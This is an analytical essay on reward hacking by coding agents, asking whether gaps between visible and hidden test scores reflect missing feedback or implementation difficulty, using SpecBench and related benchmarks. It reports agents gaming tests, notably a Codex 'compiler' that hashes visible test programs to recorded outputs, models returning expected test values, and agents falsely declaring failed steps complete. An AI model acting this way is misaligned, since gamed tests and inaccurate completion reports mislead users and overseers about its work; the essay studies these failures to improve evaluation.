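# Telling missing optimisation signal from implementation difficulty when coding agents game their tests

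## The gap between visible and hidden test scores, and two explanations for it

A coding agent is a language model that, largely by itself, reads a specification, writes code, runs it and revises it based on the results. Agents now produce more code than developers can read, so developers judge most of it by running automated tests. A program can pass all of these tests and still fall well short of its specification.

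Suppose an agent has to build a SQL database. The specification describes the parts of the query language: SELECT picks columns from a table, JOIN combines the rows of two tables, GROUP BY collects rows into groups, and HAVING filters the groups. The agent has tests for each part, writes separate code for each part, and passes all the tests. Then a user joins a table of employees to a table of departments, groups the result by a column from the departments table, and filters the groups with HAVING. The query fails because the grouping code can't find a column that the joining code introduced. One database of this kind passed 100% of the tests that the agent could run and 35% of another set that the agent never saw.

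Perhaps nothing rewarded the agent for making the database's parts work together, or perhaps it could not have built one in which they do. Either would produce the same pair of scores, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

### Specification gaming and the reward hacking gap

Researchers call this kind of result specification gaming, or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The word "specification" is a little confusing in coding tasks, because the agent games the test suite used to check its work, while the written specification is the best available statement of the intended outcome.

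In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define specification gaming as an action that scores highly on an evaluation function but that developers or users did not intend. They note that some researchers use "reward hacking" only for exploits during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation function, which makes it a synonym for specification gaming. Neither definition mentions a motive, so both an agent that set out to cheat and one that honestly tried to build a whole database and failed would count, provided the program scores well and misses the intent. Calling the SQL database a case of specification gaming therefore does not identify its cause.

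Measuring the shortfall takes two suites of tests. Visible tests are those that the agent can run while it works, and that decide which of its work survives. Held-out tests cover the same specification, but the agent never sees them and evaluators use them only for scoring. The reward hacking gap is the difference in pass rates:

gap = (pass rate on visible tests) − (pass rate on held-out tests)

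For the SQL database, the gap is 100 − 35 = 65 percentage points. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) defines a stricter measure, the probability that a program passes every visible test minus the probability that it passes every hidden one. Under that definition, a database that fails one hidden query counts the same as one that fails them all. The SQL example would contribute 100 points instead of 65, so figures from the two measures are not comparable.

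The gap between visible and hidden test scores is only informative if the hidden tests require nothing that the specification omits. *Relic* (2026) states that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a specification requires a program to read any valid file in JSON, a common text format for data, then an unfamiliar JSON file is a fair hidden test. If the specification asks only for JSON and CSV, a hidden test of a third format is unfair, and we learn nothing about the agent when it fails. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken, and the faults it lists include hidden tests that enforce requirements missing from the prompt.

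### How SpecBench is built

In May 2026 Zhao and colleagues released SpecBench, a benchmark designed around this gap. Its 30 systems-programming tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines of Python, to an operating system kernel, with about 110,000 lines of C. Each task has a specification that states every requirement and a visible test suite that exercises features one at a time. The held-out suite consists largely of composition tests, which need several specified features to work together. The JSON parser has 45 visible and 178 held-out tests, while the SQL database has 15 and 11, so each held-out test changes the database's score by about nine percentage points.

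The reference implementation for each task passes both the visible and hidden test suites, so the two suites don't contradict each other. A given agent may still be unable to write such a program in the time it has.

Zhao and colleagues ran existing agents, among them Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, inside an outer search loop, without training any models. With AIDE, a tree-search tool, the agent writes several drafts and then debugs or improves them, so the attempts branch. Each step is limited to ten minutes (twenty for compilers), and a whole search usually takes two to four hours. The loop scores the attempts on the visible tests and keeps the best. Other loops in the study refine a single line of attempts.

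This arrangement favours high-scoring code even if the agent ignores its score, because the loop discards low-scoring attempts and builds on high-scoring ones. In one run on the C compiler task, the loop passed over a genuine compiler and selected a shortcut, meaning a way to pass the tests without building what the specification describes. Such blatant cases are rare. The more common fault is the one in the SQL database, which Zhao and colleagues call feature isolation. Each feature works alone, but the features share no state, so combinations of them fail.

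Newer models that have overtaken those in SpecBench show the same pattern. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine frontier models long chains of engineering tasks, many with public checks and nearly all with hidden grading. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a layout engine for CSS, the language that styles web pages. The engine passed every public test but got the size of floats, which are page elements that text flows around, wrong. The public suite had 2 tests of float layout, and the hidden suite had 22. This is a single run, and Zeng and colleagues do not calculate a gap across their tasks, so it is hard to say whether the gap has narrowed since SpecBench.

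### Missing signal

An optimisation signal is feedback to an agent, or to the process training it, that shows whether a behaviour is present and favours work that has it. The missing-signal explanation is that the agent could have built the combined behaviour but had no such feedback about it.

The SQL database shows how this could work. For joins and groups to work together, the agent needs one shared record of which columns exist, which table each came from and what aliases they have. Building that record takes effort and risks breaking code that already passes, but it can't raise the visible score because the separate handlers already pass every visible test. A search loop that compares a well-designed database with a badly designed one scores both at 100%, so it has no basis for choosing between them. Sion and April make the same point in terms of sets. Far more programs pass a visible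 suite than satisfy the specification, and the agent can stop at any program that passes. It seems plausible that an agent will usually first reach one that takes less effort to write.

The missing-signal explanation concerns what the selection process favours, and the specification isn't used to score the agent's code. The agent can still read the specification, and a competent engineer wouldn't need a test to know that GROUP BY should work after a JOIN. That is a fair point about what the agent ought to do, but it has less force as an objection to this explanation.

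In at least one case, feedback seems to have limited the agent more than coding skill did. *The Observability Gap* (2026) describes an agent that had to place trees, cars and a house in a 3D scene, with feedback only on how the result looked. After a complaint about missing objects, the agent placed them but left the house out of its collision checks, so objects overlapped. After a complaint about overlap, it put everything back into the checks, the placement step timed out, and objects went missing again. The agent had already shown that it could write the necessary utility functions, but it lacked the code-level information to tell which fault caused each symptom. Still, a stronger agent might have found the cause by inspecting its own collision code, so lack of information can't be sharply separated from lack of ability.

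If missing signal fully explains why a program fails the hidden composition tests, the same agent will fix the program once those tests are made visible and nothing else changes.

### Implementation difficulty

The rival explanation is implementation difficulty, meaning that the agent cannot build the behaviour within its budget even when someone checks and rewards it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in the SpecBench tasks where the gap barely changed after they added composition tests to the visible suite, the compositions are "genuinely difficult to implement rather than merely lacking optimization signal".

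The difficulty explanation rests on the fact that making features work together is a different kind of work from writing each one. An agent can write a handler for HAVING while looking at a few hundred lines of code. Making HAVING work after any combination of joins, aliases and aggregates requires a design that works across the whole program, and fixing one combination can break another. The number of combinations also grows quickly, with ten features forming 45 pairs and far more groups of three or four. On this view, the agent wrote isolated handlers because it could get no further. The visible score is high because the visible tests cover the easy part of the specification, and a test for the hard part would only have revealed the failure sooner.

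Difficulty can also lead to outright shortcuts. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported that the model sometimes returned the expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution, typically after several failed attempts at one. The shortcut therefore looks more like a fallback than a plan. But it worked only because the tests accepted it, so the behaviour is evidence of a weak check as well as a hard problem.

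The same mixture appears in an example that predates coding agents. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward, and a better one would surely not have reinforced the flip. But they also call the intended movement "relatively difficult", and the example doesn't show whether the arm would have learned to stack under a correct reward or learned nothing at all.

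How difficult a task is depends on the agent and its budget, including how much time it has. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time available. This counts against the idea that agents fail because they run out of time. It doesn't show that they would have succeeded by continuing, and Zeng and colleagues say they cannot determine this from their runs.

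### Feedback during a task and reward during training

Optimisation signal can affect an agent both during training and during a task. In reinforcement learning, rewards change the model's weights and so shape its habits on every later task. During a task, test results guide the agent's next edit and help decide which attempt is kept. SpecBench varies only the feedback within a task. An agent in SpecBench may ignore an untested requirement because nothing in the task rewards meeting it, or because training taught it that its job is to pass tests.

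In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models on competitive programming problems, with up to three attempts at each. Between attempts, the models saw error messages from the public tests only. The reward was +1 if the final program passed all public and private tests, and −1 if it failed any. The private tests were included partly to stop the model from earning reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

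Their results also show how much the value of feedback depends on the model. The table gives the share of test problems that Llama 3.1 models solved with three independent attempts and with three successive attempts with feedback in between.

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
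| 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Feedback made almost no difference to scores before training, but similar feedback raised them by six to ten points after training. So when an experimenter adds feedback and sees no improvement, the behaviour is not necessarily too hard to build, because the agent may be bad at using feedback. These models are small by current standards and the problems are short, but the same reasoning applies to larger models and longer problems.

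Training can also teach agents to pursue the wrong goal. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) studied an agent that operated business software by writing code. Bad imports and wrong field names raised errors at once, but breaches of business policy raised none, and the agent almost always reported success. The paper suggests that training with dense feedback about code had in effect taught agents to treat code that runs as a completed task, but this is conjecture because the study did not vary the training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of training by comparing four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of specification gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. They also observed that the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into the harder tasks to exploit them, so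 some of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a stronger inclination to game.

### What a visible test does

Even within a single task, a visible test gives the agent both information and an incentive. The agent learns that a particular query fails, and perhaps why. Passing the test also raises the score that determines which attempt survives and when the work is finished. If a researcher adds a composition test to the visible suite and the agent then fixes the composition, either the information or the incentive could explain the fix. The agent may have misread the specification and learned of its mistake from the test, or it may have understood the specification but had no reason to fix the composition until doing so raised its score.

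In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) show that test results can both give agents useful information and become their definition of finished. They asked two production agents to rebuild a table component for web pages as a reusable library, and graded the result with 222 hidden tests. In some runs, the agents could get oracle feedback, meaning results from the grading tests while they worked, but not the tests' code. Agents without this feedback scored between 148 and 189. In the 11 runs where agents used it, they scored 221 or 222. But the tests ran against a demonstration page, and in 7 of those 11 runs the agent wrote at least one of the tested functions directly into that page, leaving the library's version unused or missing.

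It is difficult to give a builder information about faults without also giving it a reward to optimise. Sion and April propose that an independent verifier keep its tests secret and send the builder only reproducible counterexamples, such as a sequence of requests and the wrong response. The builder then learns about a fault without receiving a test suite to optimise against. But it still has to stop each counterexample from reproducing, so some reward comes with the information.

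### Why the cause matters

The two explanations call for different remedies. If signal is missing, developers should write better tests, especially tests of features in combination, and the agent they already have will then be able to implement the behaviour. Paying for a stronger model would be an indirect way to make up for weak tests. If the behaviour is too difficult for the agent, developers need a stronger agent or a smaller task, because more tests will mostly confirm that the agent fails and may add pressure to find a shortcut.

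Without either of those, the developer needs an honest report that the work is incomplete. Agents do not yet provide such reports reliably. Zeng and colleagues found that in 52% of failed steps the agent declared the step complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that giving agents an explicit option to "bail out" of a task substantially reduced specification gaming but did not eliminate it.

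Many gaps probably have both causes, so it is useful to divide them into two parts. The recoverable part disappears when someone adds signal and keeps the agent, the budget and the held-out tests the same, while the remainder stays. If a gap of 65 points falls to 20 once composition tests are visible, 45 points were recoverable and the remainder is 20. The remainder is only an upper limit on what difficulty explains under those conditions, because the added tests may have missed some combinations, or the agent may have made poor use of the results.

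## What the gap measures, and what else can produce it

The example of a gap that falls from 65 points to 20 depends on the visible score staying the same, which it often won't. The gap is the visible score minus the held-out score, so it can shrink because the held-out score rises or because the visible score falls. Suppose a program passes 95% of its visible tests and 60% of its held-out tests, a gap of 35 points. If the visible score drops to 75% after a change to the setup and the held-out score stays at 60%, the gap falls to 15 points even though the program works no better than before.

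### A bad program can have a small gap

On the C compiler task in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), gaps for agents in the AIDE search loop ranged from 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55. The zeros came from compilers that did not work, since a program that fails every test has no gap.

Ranking programs by gap can also favour one that passes fewer held-out tests, as happens with two working compilers on the same task. One, from a search run, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests, a gap of 10 points. The other is Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, outside SpecBench. It passed 97.8% and 83.3%, so its gap is larger, at 14.5 points, even though it passed almost twice as many held-out tests.

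When the visible score is close to 100%, as it is in most SpecBench settings, the gap is roughly 100 minus the held-out score, so it adds little information to the held-out score. We can tell from a large gap that the program fails many hidden tests, but not why it fails them.

Small held-out suites also make scores noisy. If the SQL database's 11 held-out queries were a random draw from all the queries the specification allows, a database that can handle 60% of allowed queries would score between 4 and 9 out of 11 (36% to 82%) in about 94% of draws. For the JSON parser's 178 held-out tests, the equivalent range is about 53% to 67%. All agents face the same 11 queries, so this noise matters less for comparing two agents on the task than for judging how good their databases are.

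### Splitting the gap

To separate the recoverable part of a gap from the remainder, we need three scores. Let V be the visible score, H the held-out score under the ordinary tests, and H* the held-out score that the same agent reaches when someone adds signal. Subtracting H* and adding it back gives

gap = V − H = (V − H*) + (H* − H)

The recoverable part of the gap is H* − H, and the remainder is V − H*. With illustrative scores of V = 95, H = 60 and H* = 82, the recoverable part is 22 points and the remainder is 13, which add up to the gap of 35.

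V has to be the original score on the original visible tests. Composition tests make the visible suite harder, so the agent's score on the enlarged suite, V*, may well be lower. If V* is 88, the new gap is 88 − 82 = 6 points. The gap has fallen by 29 points, but the held-out score has risen by only 22, and the other 7 points are the drop in the visible score. In general,

fall in the gap = (V − V*) + (H* − H)

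Zhao and colleagues report their experiment with added composition tests as changes in the gap, so a fall there is not necessarily all recovery.

H* can also be lower than H. If the extra tests lead the agent to break working code and H* is 50, the recoverable part is −10 points and the remainder is 45. In that case the added signal did harm, at least in the form the agent received it.

The recoverable part can also be overestimated. If the added tests closely resemble the held-out ones, the agent can raise H* by fitting those particular cases, and its code may be no better on other combinations. The split is informative only if the added tests exercise the same kind of behaviour as the held-out tests without copying them.

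### Why the remainder is only an upper bound

As long as the added tests don't reveal the hidden ones, the gap that remains includes whatever implementation difficulty contributes, along with everything else the added tests didn't fix.

One such thing is a failure to check. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, includes failure analyses that each cover all eight attempts by one model at one task. Seven of them concern the tasks where visible scores were the worst guide to hidden performance. In five of those, the main failure was that the agent did not test its work on cases like the hidden ones. On a task that involved replaying SQL, an Opus model stopped about an hour early because it believed there was little left to gain, but it had not tried larger, unfamiliar workloads. On another task, it never tested an unusual first batch of a million rows at full size. The first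 failure is hard to attribute to inability, since the agent had an hour left. If an agent that works like this receives composition tests and still fails some hidden ones, the loss still counts towards the remainder. Each analysis covers only one model, so the analyses illustrate how attempts fail but don't show how often.

The remainder also depends on the agent and its budget. A stronger model, or the same model with twice the time, might reach an H* of 92 instead of 82, which would reduce the remainder from 13 points to 3 even though the tests and specification stayed the same.

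The remainder measures only the difficulty that appears as a difference between the two suites, not how hard the whole task is. In the illustration, the agent also fails 5% of the visible tests, and the gap doesn't include those failures. If a compiler doesn't work at all, the gap is zero even though the task was entirely beyond the agent.

### Hidden tests that demand what the specification omits

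If we attribute the gap to missing signal or to difficulty, we assume that the hidden tests check what the specification requires. If they don't, a gap can appear even when the agent built everything it was asked to build.

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour is correct. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) uses the term "specification-oracle gap" for cases where passing the tests requires information missing from the task description, such as a constant's name, a module's path or the exact wording of a message. The risk is greatest when a benchmark takes its tests from an existing project, because the project's developers wrote those tests for code they could see.

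Ding audited a benchmark of this kind. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 tasks built from the histories of seven open-source repositories. Each task, or milestone, is a group of code changes that serves one development goal. Agents work through a series of milestones, building on their own earlier code. The best score was 38.03%, compared with more than 80% on isolated tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to poor long-term maintenance and errors that spread from one milestone to the next.

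The static audit analyses code in five programming languages without running it. It classifies every name, path and literal value that a scored test depends on, to find those that the specification neither states nor allows an agent to infer. On held-out data its precision was 89.2% and its recall 92.9%, so about one flag in ten was wrong and the audit missed about one real case in fourteen.

Of the 98 milestones, 25 contained a test that depended on an unstated name or path that an agent could not infer. Ding also examined 35 published runs. Build units, the parts of a project that compile together, failed in 80.6% of runs when they had such a dependency, versus 48.4% for comparable units without one.

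A difference of 32 points is large, but units that depend on hidden names might also be harder in ways that the comparison did not capture. To test the effect of the names alone, Ding took the reference solution, which is correct by construction, and withheld a single hidden name from it. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled. An agent that wrote equally good code but chose a different name would have failed in the same way, and would have got no credit even for behaviour that worked. The intervention does not establish how many of the agents' actual failures had this cause alone, and nearly half of the comparable units failed even though they did not depend on a hidden name.

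Removing the affected tests left the ranking of agents largely intact, but it shifted scores within repositories because the tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names. The stable ranking is reassuring for a leaderboard, but less so for anyone studying the reward hacking gap, which depends on the level of the scores.

### Tests that are too strict about behaviour

Tests can also be too strict about what a program does. One task in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of 500 coding tasks, is to fix a date widget that crashes when a request contains a very large year. The hidden test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", which the task doesn't mention. The widget already returns other invalid dates as the user entered them. A fix that did the same here would prevent the crash but fail the test.

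To find tests like this, Aggarwal and Hu (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026) gave two language models each task's specification and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models flagged it. This method flagged 89% of the tasks that human auditors had found overspecified and 4% of those known to be fine. It flagged 23% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro.

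On Verified, an average of 31% of the top 30 submissions solved a flagged task, against 88% for the other tasks. Difficulty may explain only part of this gap, because many of the failed patches on flagged tasks appear to have been correct fixes. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests and regraded 2,186 of these patches, and 61% passed. Some of that increase probably reflects tests that had become too weak, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the model had to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged.

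*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) compares code generated from incomplete descriptions of research methods with code generated after someone has filled in the missing detail. The added detail raised the share of cases that passed every test from 45% to 85%. Anyone who saw only the first set of results could easily have mistaken the extra failures for a lack of skill.

Faulty tests can widen either part of the gap. In the example with scores of 95, 60 and 82, suppose that 10% of the held-out tests depend on names that the specification leaves out. If the added visible tests don't reveal the names, the agent keeps failing those held-out tests, and 10 of the 13 points in the remainder have nothing to do with difficulty. If the added tests do reveal the names, the agent copies them and H* rises, so 10 of the 22 recoverable points come from repairing the specification and only 12 could come from rewarding a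 behaviour that the agent had neglected.

### Whether a passing reference is enough

For each task, SpecBench has a reference program that passes all the tests, so the tests can be satisfied together. One passing program can't establish that the specification implies the tests, because that would require every program that meets the specification to pass them.

Tasks in the SWE-bench family can pass such a check and still be faulty. Their hidden tests must fail before the original fix and pass after it, so each task has a passing reference by design, yet Aggarwal and Hu flagged between a quarter and a third of the tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a task whose prompt specifies one space at the start of a line in a table of contents. The hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the prompt exactly will fail.

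Execution checks miss other faults as well. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which builds tasks for diagnosing agents' failures, required that the reference succeed on each candidate task and that doing nothing fail. Over 1,451 rounds of building, these two checks rejected 349 candidates, and a reviewer then rejected another 638 that had passed both. The reviewer found 220 cases in which the instruction omitted a rule needed to solve the task. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) explains why execution checks miss such faults. Running code can show that a change alters behaviour on an input that the hidden tests exercise, but not that the specification requires the value the tests expect.

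A stronger check is to keep whoever writes the tests apart from whoever writes the reference. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), a test author and a reference author work from the same specification in separate workspaces. When the reference passes, two independent readings of the specification agree, which is much better evidence than a pass from a reference and tests developed together. The two readings could still share an unstated assumption, especially if both authors are instances of the same model.

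Another remedy is to state more of the requirements. In *FeatureArc* (2026), each specification comes with an interface contract that lists the names, signatures, constants and error messages an agent needs. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that agents in ProgramBench have to rebuild an existing program. The documentation covers only part of the required behaviour, but agents can run the original program to observe the rest. So an unstated requirement can be fair if the agent has some way to discover it.

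*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tries to separate unclear specifications from hard ones directly. When two models had both failed a task, reviewing models looked for behaviour that the hidden tests required but the specification omitted. They flagged 294 specifications among those still eligible for the benchmark, and all 294 were rewritten. GPT-5.6-Sol made four new attempts at each and solved 75, while harness failures cut short the validation of the other 219. It's unclear how many of the 75 it would have solved with four more attempts at the original specifications. Another 575 specifications in the benchmark went unsolved although the reviewers found nothing missing, and the paper classes these as "hard but fair". That label is reasonable, but it depends on the reviewers having noticed every omission.

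*TestJack* (2026) treats an unstated requirement as ambiguous if more than half of the models skip it. This rule makes sense for protecting agents from unfair tests, but it would be a poor way to study missing signal. Most agents might skip a requirement because nothing rewards it or because it's hard, and either case would count as ambiguity under this rule.

Zhao and colleagues state that SpecBench's specification requires every combination in the held-out tests and mentions that users will combine features. The tests also use SQL queries, C programs and similar inputs that have a standard meaning, so a program's internal names should matter less. Ding checked four other benchmarks. Where the specifications were release notes or summaries by language models, a third or more of the tasks had specification-oracle gaps. Almost none did where someone had screened the tasks or written them for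 their tests. SpecBench seems closer to the second group. A hidden SQL test could still require rows in an order that the specification leaves open, and a reference solution that passes would not reveal this.

### The objection that the gap is ordinary overfitting

Zhao and colleagues hold that if the specification is complete and every hidden test is fair, a positive gap "reflects the agent gaming the proxy", where the proxy is the visible score. One objection is that any program developed against a limited set of tests tends to do worse on new ones, even if the developer worked honestly.

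Selection alone can produce a gap. Suppose ten drafts of a program would each pass 80% of all the tests that the specification could justify, and each is scored on 50 visible tests. If chance affects each draft separately, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average. On new tests of the same kind, that draft will score about 80%, which leaves a gap of about eight points.

Harder hidden tests widen the gap. Suppose each feature works in 95% of the situations where a test might use it, and faults in different features are independent. A test of a single feature then passes 95% of the time, and a test that needs four features passes 0.95⁴, or about 81% of the time. The program has a gap of about 14 points because small faults add up, even if its features share state properly.

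Held-out suites are finite too, so the gap can also understate the true shortfall. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines patches that agents wrote from a structured but informal specification. Patches that behaved differently from the correct one on some input accounted for 17.8 points of the pass rate on hidden tests. A held-out score can therefore overstate a program's correctness even when nobody has optimised against the held-out tests.

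Part of the disagreement is about what counts as gaming. Zhao and colleagues, in an earlier study that they reprint with SpecBench, say that reward hacking on one benchmark "corresponds to overfitting the public instance set". Since specification gaming requires no motive, overfitting can count as gaming. But the missing-signal explanation makes the causal claim that the agent would have built the missing behaviour if something had rewarded it. A positive gap doesn't establish that claim, whether or not we call the gap gaming.

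Claude's C Compiler is a useful test of the objection because its developers never optimised it against SpecBench's visible tests. They used the GCC torture suite, more than 900 C programs that compiler developers use to check that valid code compiles and runs correctly. The compiler's gap of 14.5 points comes almost entirely from invalid programs. For example, it accepts code with a `break` outside any loop, which a C compiler should reject. It passes over 97% of the tests that combine features in valid programs. So a gap of this size can appear even when nobody has fitted a program to the visible suite. The gap also fits the missing-signal explanation fairly well, because the torture suite never checks that a compiler rejects bad code. Nobody tested whether Claude would have met such checks if they had been added, but rejecting a stray `break` is surely easier than much of what the compiler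 already does.

Subtracting a baseline is one way to allow for ordinary causes of the gap. *OWE-Bench* does this on a task about designing concrete buildings, comparing the agents' gap with that of the best-known designs on the same two sets of cases. The agents' gap was larger by 0.107 units of reward (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set, so not all of the excess is overfitting.

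The same method would not work with SpecBench's reference implementations, because they pass every test and so have a gap of zero no matter how much harder the hidden suite is. The baseline has to come from imperfect programs that nobody selected on the visible tests. Claude's C Compiler is the closest available example, and its gap is about 40 points smaller than the median for agents in the AIDE loop. But it is a 186,000-line program built under continuous human supervision, so those 40 points combine the effect of optimising against the visible tests with a large difference in effort and guidance.

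## What the code and the transcripts reveal

Programs with the same gap can have very different faults, and reading the code is the most direct way to find them. Zhao and colleagues inspected representative SpecBench programs by hand and sorted the agents' output into four categories: genuine solutions, deliberate exploits, feature isolation, and edge-case gaps, where a program mostly works but mishandles less common inputs.

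A deliberate exploit shows that code can pass the visible tests without doing the real work. It is little evidence about ability, because the agent didn't do that work. We would expect feature isolation whether the cause is missing signal or difficulty. A missed edge case often takes only a few lines to fix, which is evidence against difficulty, but the agent has to think of the case first, and that also takes skill.

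Deliberate exploits are rare in SpecBench. Feature isolation and edge-case gaps account for a substantial share of programs across the agents, and weaker models produce more feature isolation and fewer genuine solutions. That pattern fits the difficulty explanation, since a weaker model is presumably worse at designing a program whose parts share state. But Zhao and colleagues also suggest that stronger models are better at inferring the intent behind the specification. If so, they may build untested behaviour that a weaker model would leave out even if it could build it.

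### A lookup table in place of a compiler

The most blatant exploit came from Codex on the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler already on the machine, and stored the output of each in a 2,900-line hash table, indexed by a short fingerprint of the program's source code. When Codex's "compiler" receives a program, it computes the fingerprint, looks up the recorded output and emits assembly code that prints it. It skips the normal work of a compiler, which is to split source code into tokens, work out its structure and generate machine instructions from it. A program that differs from a visible test by one character would presumably fail.

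The lookup table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out tests. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out tests. The AIDE search loop ranks candidates by visible score, so it selected the lookup table.

This is strong evidence about selection. Codex wrote both programs in the same run, and the loop chose the one that passed no hidden tests. Codex had already passed 43% of those tests, so a lack of ability can't explain the drop to zero.

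The other 57 points are less clear. The genuine compiler also failed nearly half of the visible tests, so the tests gave a signal for many of the features it lacked, but Codex had not yet got them working. Those features may have been too hard, or the search may have moved on too soon. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether the lookup table grew out of the genuine compiler or came from a separate draft. If Codex gave up on the compiler after several failed repairs, difficulty probably prompted the shortcut. But an agent in AIDE sees only its own branch of the search, so if the drafts were separate, Codex may have written the table without seeing the compiler.

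### Undoing the exploit

Undoing an exploit and scoring the work again is one way to measure what the exploit contributes. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) does this in a small simulated office task. An agent has to check orders against delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete. It can inflate the score by dropping unfinished orders from the report or by marking them complete.

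Kezendirane scripted three episodes in which the agent handled three of six orders correctly and still scored 100%. In the first, it dropped the other three orders, and in the second, it marked them complete without doing the work. Undoing either manipulation cut the score to 50%. In the third, the agent attempted all six orders but made mistakes in three. The score stayed at 100% because there was no manipulation to undo.

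In the same test, deleting the lookup-table compiler's table leaves a program that passes no tests, so the exploit accounts for the whole visible score. The SQL database that scored 100% and 35% has no comparable part to delete. Its separate handlers all do real work, and its fault is that they lack a shared record.

Kezendirane criticises SpecBench for counting the whole gap as reward hacking when most of it comes from faults like the database's. That criticism is fair if "hacking" implies intent, but the definition used here does not require intent. Undoing an exploit shows how the agent got its score, but not whether it could have earned the same score honestly. Kezendirane also notes that the labels do not separate deliberate shortcuts from confusion.

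Zhao and colleagues say that the database's fault "emerges naturally from optimizing individual feature-level checks". The code is consistent with that, but also with an agent that considered a shared design and judged it too hard. An abandoned, half-working column resolver in the run would be evidence of difficulty, but we can't tell from the finished program alone whether the agent tried to build one.

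### A compiler that accepts invalid programs

Sorting the failed tests by type can be more informative than reading the code. The failures of Claude's C Compiler are heavily concentrated on invalid programs, as the make-up of the held-out suite shows. The totals alone, 97.8% and 83.3%, might suggest that it is slightly unreliable at everything.

The 299 held-out tests include 88 that combine features, 150 from the GCC torture suite, and 61 invalid programs that a compiler should reject. A score of 83.3% means about 50 failures. The compiler passes over 97% of the valid programs that combine features. If that rate holds for all 238 valid programs, at most 7 of the failures are valid programs, and at least 43 are invalid programs that the compiler accepted. On valid programs alone, the gap would be less than one point.

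The compiler was required to reject invalid programs, but it largely doesn't. It accepts a function call with too many arguments, a variable declared twice in the same scope, and a text string assigned to a decimal number. The torture suite tests only valid programs, so it gave Claude no reason to add these checks.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes also having the agents compile real software, including SQLite, Redis and the Linux kernel. Those projects consist of valid code too, so a compiler that never rejects anything is not penalised on them. This strengthens the case that the optimisation signal was missing.

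Zhao and colleagues go further and conclude that the gap does not come "from the model's capability or the human's oversight". The claim about oversight is doubtful. They describe a compiler built under continuous human supervision, but Carlini describes 16 agents working "without active human intervention" and says most of his own effort went into tests and other feedback. They may also have examined a later version, since theirs has 186,000 lines and Carlini reports 100,000.

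### Whether ability was the cause

The claim about capability is more plausible for some of the missing checks than for others. To reject a duplicate label in a `switch` statement, a compiler only has to compare each label with the earlier ones. Detecting a variable declared twice in the same scope also seems feasible, because Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that the compiler already handles some of C's more awkward scoping rules.

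Type errors are a harder case. The same review found that the compiler does essentially no type checking; for example, it accepts arithmetic on whole structures. A proper type checker affects much of the program, and Carlini reports that the compiler had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities", with new features and fixes often breaking old ones. Still, none of the limitations he lists concerns invalid programs, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone asked Claude for a type checker and it failed to write one.

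Another part of the same compiler illustrates failure through difficulty. To boot Linux on an ordinary PC, the compiler needs to generate 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes, but Claude's version came to more than 60. The size limit was a clear check, and Carlini says he tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations, apparently including this one. Claude never met the limit, and the compiler uses GCC for this step instead. Carlini calls that cheating, but Claude's shortcut followed a failure to meet a requirement that was being checked.

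The compiler therefore contains one failure that looks like missing signal and another that looks like difficulty. The project's history distinguishes them, because it shows a check and failed attempts for the second but no sign of either for the first.

Derek Jones, who writes Shape of Code, suggests a third cause for the failures on invalid programs. Models learn mostly from published code that compiles, so they rarely see the errors that a compiler has to catch. If he is right, the weakness began in training, and we can't tell whether a few visible tests of invalid programs would have fixed it, because the model may have needed only a reminder or may have been bad at catching these errors.

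In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones also found that at least one of the compiler's optimisations appears to do nothing, although there is code meant to perform it. Jones observes that noticing such a failure is a very different skill from implementing the optimisation. This complicates the idea of difficulty, because an agent may be able to build a feature but unable to notice, without a test, that it doesn't work.

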